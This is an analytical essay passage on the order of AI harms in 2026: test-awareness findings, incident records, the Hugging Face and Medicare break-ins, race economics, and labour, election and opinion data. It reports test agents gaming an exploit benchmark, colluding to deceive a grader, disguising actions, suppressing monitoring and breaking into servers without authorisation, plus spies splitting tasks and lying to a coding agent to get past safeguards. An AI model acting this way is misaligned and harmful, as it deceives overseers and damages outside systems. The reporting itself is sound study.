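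A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which this suspicion affected its behaviour. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated.

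Passing a behaviour test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes 98% of the time. If a dangerous model can't recognise the test and passes only 20% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. If it does recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to 9.7%.

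Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident that led AISI to pause its tests and found that the earlier Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. A failed test can therefore still warn of loss of control, but a pass is much less reassuring than it was when models seldom suspected a test.

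## What recorded security incidents show, and what followed them

Incident records cover what people have done with AI outside the laboratory and, since the summer of 2026, what AI agents have done without being asked. They clearly show that AI-enabled security failures have begun, but they are a poor guide to how fast those failures are growing, because companies and journalists largely decide which ones the public hears about.

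### Who counts the incidents

Two public collections try to track AI harms of every kind. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone, and its editors group press reports of the same event as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news articles. It separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

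Both collections depend on the press, so what they measure is

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that becomes public.

The count of recorded incidents can rise because AI does more harm or because more of the harm is reported. A strange remark by a famous company's chatbot is more likely to make the news than a fraud against a small firm in a country with few reporters. Interest in AI has also grown since 2022, which would have raised the count even if AI had done no more harm.

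OpenAI's incidents give rare evidence of how many failures become public. The company told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A count based on public statements would have found about a third of them. If a new law forced OpenAI to publish every incident, the number recorded each year could triple even if its agents behaved no worse. The figures come from a lawsuit against the company, and they don't show how serious the unpublished incidents were.

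Disclosure rules also affect which kinds of incident appear in the record. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers without deceiving the developer or hurting anyone.

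Incident databases capture break-ins much better than social disruption, which is the main problem with using them to support a claim about order. A slow fall in hiring could do far more damage than a break-in and never be logged as an incident. Anyone who infers the order of harms from these databases will tend to find security failures first.

### Spies who used a coding agent

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a spying campaign that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic had noticed the suspicious use two months earlier and believed with high confidence that the group behind it was working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that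 the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a security firm test defences.

Around this time, models working alone rarely got past the early stages of AISI's simulated networks. The spies got further partly because people chose the targets and checked the results. They had to check because Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and some security researchers complained that it had released no technical traces for others to examine.

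The campaign was clearly misuse, and it fits the argument that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to change. The operators did not buy special equipment or retrain a workforce.

### More flaws found, and perhaps more harm

The next step came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which selected organisations could use to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

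Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Attackers exploited a steady share of recorded flaws, but the total was much larger in 2026. At 1.4%, they exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded that year, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. If AI had mainly been finding obscure flaws that no criminal would bother with, the share should have fallen. The 2026 share may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn.

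The number of exploited flaws can double without the harm doubling. In 2023 a criminal group used a single flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, while many exploited flaws affect only a handful of victims. Flaws also exist in software before anyone finds them, so if a defender finds and repairs one first, attackers have one fewer to use.

Much therefore depends on how fast people make and install fixes. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers take 40 days to work out an attack once the flaw is public, so the hospital is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the hospital is exposed for 25 days, and it has more fixes to install than before. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

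Repairs to the flaws that Anthropic's project found have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, and many maintainers are volunteers who now receive far more reports than they can handle.

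The flaw counts are good evidence that AI has changed how people find flaws, but weak evidence about harm. Insurance claims, ransom payments and the time victims need to recover would measure harm better.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Human spies ran the espionage campaign, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

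OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a hidden code from a program by using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for distributing software. The main events followed quickly:

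1. On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually joined.
2. They soon worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they began large joint projects to deceive it.
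3. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords that someone had left exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that the site held clues to how the grader worked.
4. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.
5. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

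OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts, so the grader the agents feared did not exist. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the code it had calculated on the first night.

Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some took risks to gather information for others, though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. They had developed this method to fool the grader rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of it, but could not rule out subtler ones.

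OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. A more unusual weakness is that they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, because there was too much material to read themselves. The same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

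The direct damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The investigators think some outside process cut off the agents that stopped on 12 July, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If both accounts are right, most of the agents had been cut off before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

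### An agent in the Medicare portal

A smaller incident had already happened in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effects "relatively minor", because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's records. He also said a taskforce would look into whether the breach was illegal.

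OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay. Government emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show further delays and worry in Canberra.

The delay put the two break-ins in the wrong order for anyone following the news.

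| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a company's live database | July 2025 | July 2025 | Nobody |
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | September 2025 | November 2025 | A state-backed group |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | Nobody |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | Nobody |

The Medicare breach happened before the more serious attack on Hugging Face, as people who expect small accidents before larger ones would predict. But the breach was made public after the attack was, so it seemed to be a lesser, later incident and could not have warned anyone outside OpenAI in time.

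### Where security failure meets loss of control

In the usual three-stage order, criminals and spies cause the security failures of the first stage, and AI escapes control in the last. The break-ins of summer 2026 were on the scale of first-stage failures, but they happened because AI escaped control. Three of the four incidents in the table involved no human attacker.

Defining the stages by size alone is one way to keep the order. Both break-ins are "deviations", the lowest level on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any moment if it had known what they were doing. Under this definition, security failures still come first and catastrophe has not yet happened. But the order then no longer covers causes, so "misuse before loss of control" has to be argued separately. The recorded incidents give that claim only limited support. Criminals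 were using AI for fraud before agents could do much by themselves, but the deleted database came two months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

Stronger network defences help against both spies and stray agents, but filters that refuse harmful requests and checks on who is buying access work only against misuse. Those measures would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test, where the company had deliberately switched off the filters on hacking.

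Social disruption did not contribute to these break-ins. A larger attack would require more capable agents with similar faults, but not mass unemployment or a collapse of public trust beforehand. Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over much of the internet is based on this possibility. A society already weakened by other harms might recover more slowly, as Kasirzadeh and Bales would expect, but the attack could happen without social disruption first.

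### Why a warning might change nothing

Whether such incidents make people safer depends on what they do next. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a warning about damage will not slow a race, and its algebra shows what that prediction depends on. Let *V* be the value of the prize, all of which goes to the winner, *I* the cost of competing, *D* the damage that each side suffers if the system goes wrong, and *p* the chance that it is safe. A company that races can expect

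*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*.

If it holds back, its rival goes ahead, and its own expected payoff is −(1 − *p*) × *D*. Subtracting this from its expected payoff for going ahead leaves *p* × *V* − *I*, which does not contain *D*.

The table uses illustrative values of 100 for the prize and 20 for the cost. The company thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe, except in the last row.

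| What the company believes | If it races | If it holds back | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage would be 50, rival equally safe | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| Damage would be 200, rival equally safe | −40 | −80 | 40 |
| Damage would be 50, rival only 50% safe | 20 | −25 | 45 |
| Damage would be 200, rival only 50% safe | −40 | −100 | 60 |
| Damage would be 200, both only 30% safe | −130 | −140 | 10 |

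A warning shot that raises the expected damage from 50 to 200 makes the race a net loss, but each company still does better by racing than by letting the other win. If a company trusts its rival less than itself, the same warning shot raises the amount it gains by racing from 45 to 60.

The last row suggests that the prediction may not cover the Hugging Face case. The break-in did little damage, but companies learned from it that their agents were harder to control than they had thought, which lowers *p*. In the table, a fall in *p* from 60% to 30% cuts the gain from racing from 40 to 10, and below 20% racing brings no gain. So under the model's equations, a warning about safety can slow a race even if a warning about damage would not.

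### What companies did after the break-in

The first warnings appeared inside OpenAI before the attack. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June they gained administrator access to the shared software system, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the weakness that had given the agents this access and moved to a fresh copy of the system. It approved new experiments on 7 July, but within about a day agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

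After the attack, OpenAI built more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

In September Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, and said the break-in was one of two things that had convinced him. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Two days earlier, however, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against slowing down.

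The break-in was one of Amodei's two reasons. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement does not mention the break-in, but it says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, which is close to the logic of the race model.

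Two companies changed their plans for new models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 had been due. Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it.

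The six-week delay may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This could matter more because the wait recurs with every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a rapid rise in AI ability, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used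 the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two results only weakly confirm each other because they rest on the same assumptions.

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the longer wait, 60 days, would gain about four months. Sixty days is the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

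These responses don't refute the race model, because it concerns the final decision to deploy a system that would win the race, and nobody has faced that decision yet. The most literal reading of the model is too pessimistic, since a company that cared only about winning would not have delayed anything. But the delays were short, and the people who wanted longer ones mostly asked governments to impose them on everyone.

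### California's lawsuit

In the model, legal liability slows the race by adding a cost that companies avoid by holding back. In the second row of the table, a penalty of 100 for a system that goes wrong would remove the incentive to deploy, because a 40% chance of paying 100 cancels the gain of 40. To make companies wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two sides combined, the penalty would have to be twice the damage each side would suffer. No company could pay that for a global disaster. The paper therefore recommends that companies deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong.

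California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

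The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take any profits from the practices the state calls unlawful, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, roughly what Wijk and colleagues used in computing credits to investigate the attack. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled, and court-ordered changes to its testing could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

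Unlike the model's remedy, the suit comes after the event and depends on a court. But Bonta argues that the testing itself endangered the public, so his case doesn't rest on the damage to Hugging Face, which was small. If he wins, AI companies will have a financial reason to prevent even a loss of control that hurts nobody.

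## What labour, election and opinion data show

By the autumn of 2026 both spies and stray AI agents had broken into real computer systems, so security failures have begun. It is less clear whether social disruption has begun. Fewer young Americans are finding work in jobs that AI can partly do, but economists disagree about the cause. Political campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising in 2026, but nobody has measured its effect on votes. Social harm arguably came first, because biased algorithms hurt many thousands of people years before ChatGPT.

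### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same American firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They split occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

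Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their earlier level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. It opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

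This loss is small compared with the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, the loss would be less than 10% × 57% × 21%, or about 1.2%, of the jobs in the sample.

National data suggest an even smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who summarise their findings in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attribute part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the bureau weights its survey.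 They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

### Interest rates and other suspects

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that the occupations most exposed to AI often differ from others in these ways too, so a study can easily confuse the effects of these factors with those of AI.

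Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. To account for interest rates, they used an earlier estimate of how strongly each occupation had reacted to past changes in monetary policy. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

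| What the comparison allows for | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and the last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If AI is best at knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. But if disrupted schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the smaller figure is the better one. We can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right.

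Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a different conclusion about interest rates. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. In simplified form, their test is

*G*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *r*(*t*) + *c* × *L*(*t*),

where *G* is the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed occupations, *r* is the interest rate, and *L* is 0 before the launch of ChatGPT and 1 afterwards. Without the interest rate, the estimate of *c* is large, and AI appears to have raised unemployment in exposed jobs. With it, *c* is no longer significant. The risk in exposed jobs also began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out, which is the wrong way round if AI was to blame.

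The two studies partly describe different people. Graduates who haven't found work usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims data would miss the fall in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. This finding is a more serious challenge to the payroll study than the claims data are, because it also concerns hiring.

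But the profiles cover new jobs only up to December 2024, while the payroll gap was still widening in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain a gap this size either. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below its level before the boom.

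*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, suggests how these findings fit together. AI models were weak in 2022, so other causes probably started the fall in hiring. By 2024 models were much better and more firms used them, so an effect of AI is more plausible from then on. The brief notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline was not notable until 2024. This is the most reasonable reading of the present evidence, although how much of the decline AI caused remains unknown.

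### Graduates who took other jobs

Government records also show a fall in hiring. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Based on how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy, Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain at most a quarter of the relative decline. However, hiring fell immediately after the launch, when hardly any employer had reorganised work around AI. Some employers may have hired less because they expected better models, but such a sudden fall is also consistent with causes unrelated to AI.

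Studies that sort people by occupation can also miss people who can't get an exposed job, because those people may be counted in another category. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this by grouping graduates by college major and measuring each major's exposure by the jobs its graduates used to take. A computer science graduate who now works in a shop still counts as exposed. In the paper's September 2026 version, employment soon after graduation is down 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates, and earnings are down 13%, partly because more of them work in lower-paying sectors.

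Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026 and found none. They used a monthly government survey and compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. The calculation is

effect = change for recent graduates − change for the comparison group.

If unemployment rose from 7% to 8% among recent graduates and from 3% to 3.5% among older ones, for example, the estimate would be half a percentage point. The comparison removes the influence of interest rates only if they affect both groups equally. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the four previous summers and found no significant rise, even after adding people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Their result is consistent with the fall in earnings, because a graduate who settles for shop work counts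 as employed. The survey includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

### What the national totals can detect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations across the whole economy. A standard way to measure change in this mix is to add up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment and halve the total. If three occupations went from 50%, 30% and 20% of all jobs to 46%, 32% and 22%, the mix would have changed by (4 + 2 + 2) / 2 = 4%.

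The lab's first report found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. According to Brookings, the mix of jobs had been changing about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

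These results are good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence against the payroll study, because the occupational mix would stay the same if every software firm hired experienced programmers instead of beginners. Unemployment figures also don't show whether firms are hiring fewer beginners. SIEPR calculates that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The payroll study also finds no economy-wide job losses, so the two sides disagree mainly about one age group.

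The totals may be small partly because AI use at work is still "widespread but shallow", as Bick, Blandin and colleagues put it in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which means many workers in exposed occupations have not yet changed how they work.

The largest estimate of lost jobs has the weakest design. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment and found current employment 1.5 million jobs, or about 4.5%, below it. The report has no comparison group, so its total includes the effects of everything that has slowed white-collar hiring since 2019, such as interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring, both of which the report mentions. The latest figures point the other way. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026)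 puts October's growth at 165,000 jobs, about 70,000 of them in professional and business services, though one month is weak evidence of a turnaround.

### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the most obvious jobs for chatbots. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show lower employment than a year earlier.

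Employment is still growing in the Philippines, one of the main centres of the outsourcing industry. The industry's association says contact centre and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this growth with a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that customer support jobs would be "totally gone".

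Both figures can be right. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, and companies there may be moving calls abroad as well as automating them. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is fuelling the growth of overseas call centres. The Philippine figure also covers other outsourced office work and comes from a body that represents the industry. Neither source compares call centres with similar work that AI can't do, so the 5.3% is an upper limit on AI's effect only if the industry would not otherwise have grown.

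The labour data don't show large harm to employment, but they also don't show that job losses began after security failures. If AI has been holding back young people's hiring since 2024, that harm started before the espionage campaign of September 2025 but took economists longer to detect. Investigators can date a break-in within days, while the payroll study first reported its gap nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT.

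### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). This implies that the 2024 total was only about $60,000, and such a small base makes the multiple less informative. Some of the advertisements used AI in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a speech that never took place. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

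Spending measures how much campaigns used AI but can't show how many votes it won them. The election results don't help much either, because Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the advertisements and chose where to run them, so if their candidates did well in those places, they might have done so anyway. A proper test would run AI-made advertisements in some randomly chosen areas and ordinary ones in others, then compare the votes.

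Earlier research gives reason to expect small effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but voters still see them as advertisements. In the persuasion experiments with chatbots, the effect depended on a long conversation that people had agreed to, so those experiments also give little reason to think that a fake video changes many votes.

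Chatbots could also do harm by giving voters wrong instructions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

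A rough calculation suggests that such errors could change the result only in a very close race. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll, found that 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Suppose all of them asked one question about how to vote and 14%, or about 3% of all adults, got a wrong answer. If one in 20 of those misinformed people then failed to vote, about 0.15% of adults would lose their vote. This would help one party only to the extent that its opponents' supporters lost more votes than its own. It would also harm the people who lost their vote, whoever won.

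AI could damage public information without changing any votes. People who see fabricated speeches may come to doubt genuine ones, which would be a loss of trust in the sense used here. Measuring this would require surveying people before and after they see such advertisements, to test whether they can tell real footage from fake and whether they believe the real footage. The spending figures and error rates show only that tools that could do this damage are now widely used.

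### Public opposition

The same AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

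Many Americans have also voted against the data centres that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists the opponents' complaints as utility bills, water use and air pollution. A measure usually reaches the ballot after local people have organised to put it there, so the results overstate how strongly most towns would vote against data centres. The results are also weak evidence of fear of AI itself, since a warehouse that used as much water and power might meet the same resistance.

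This conflict counts as social disruption only if it damages institutions. A vote that officials count and developers obey does no such damage. It looks more like adaptation, because people noticed a problem and used an ordinary procedure to limit it. The conflict would become disruption if companies ignored the results, opponents attacked construction sites, or disputes over AI left governments unable to do other business. Jedlička's "social singularity", a political upheaval over AI that has yet to arrive, would be disruption of this kind, but forty lost ballot measures fall far short of it.

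The adaptation is also narrow. A town that turns away a data centre protects its water supply, but it does nothing for graduates who can't find work or for hospitals that criminals attack, and the developer may build in the next county. The votes count only a little against the theory of gradual disempowerment, because institutions still need people. Polls are weaker evidence of adaptation than votes, because someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still use it every day.

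### Algorithms that did harm before ChatGPT

The strongest objection to putting security failures first comes from older kinds of AI. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims officials should check for fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. In the wider scandal, officials wrongly accused more than 20,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh laws and human investigators caused much of the harm, and the model made it worse by directing investigators towards particular families.

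Some of these harms were invisible to the people who suffered them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program scored patients by how much it predicted they would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

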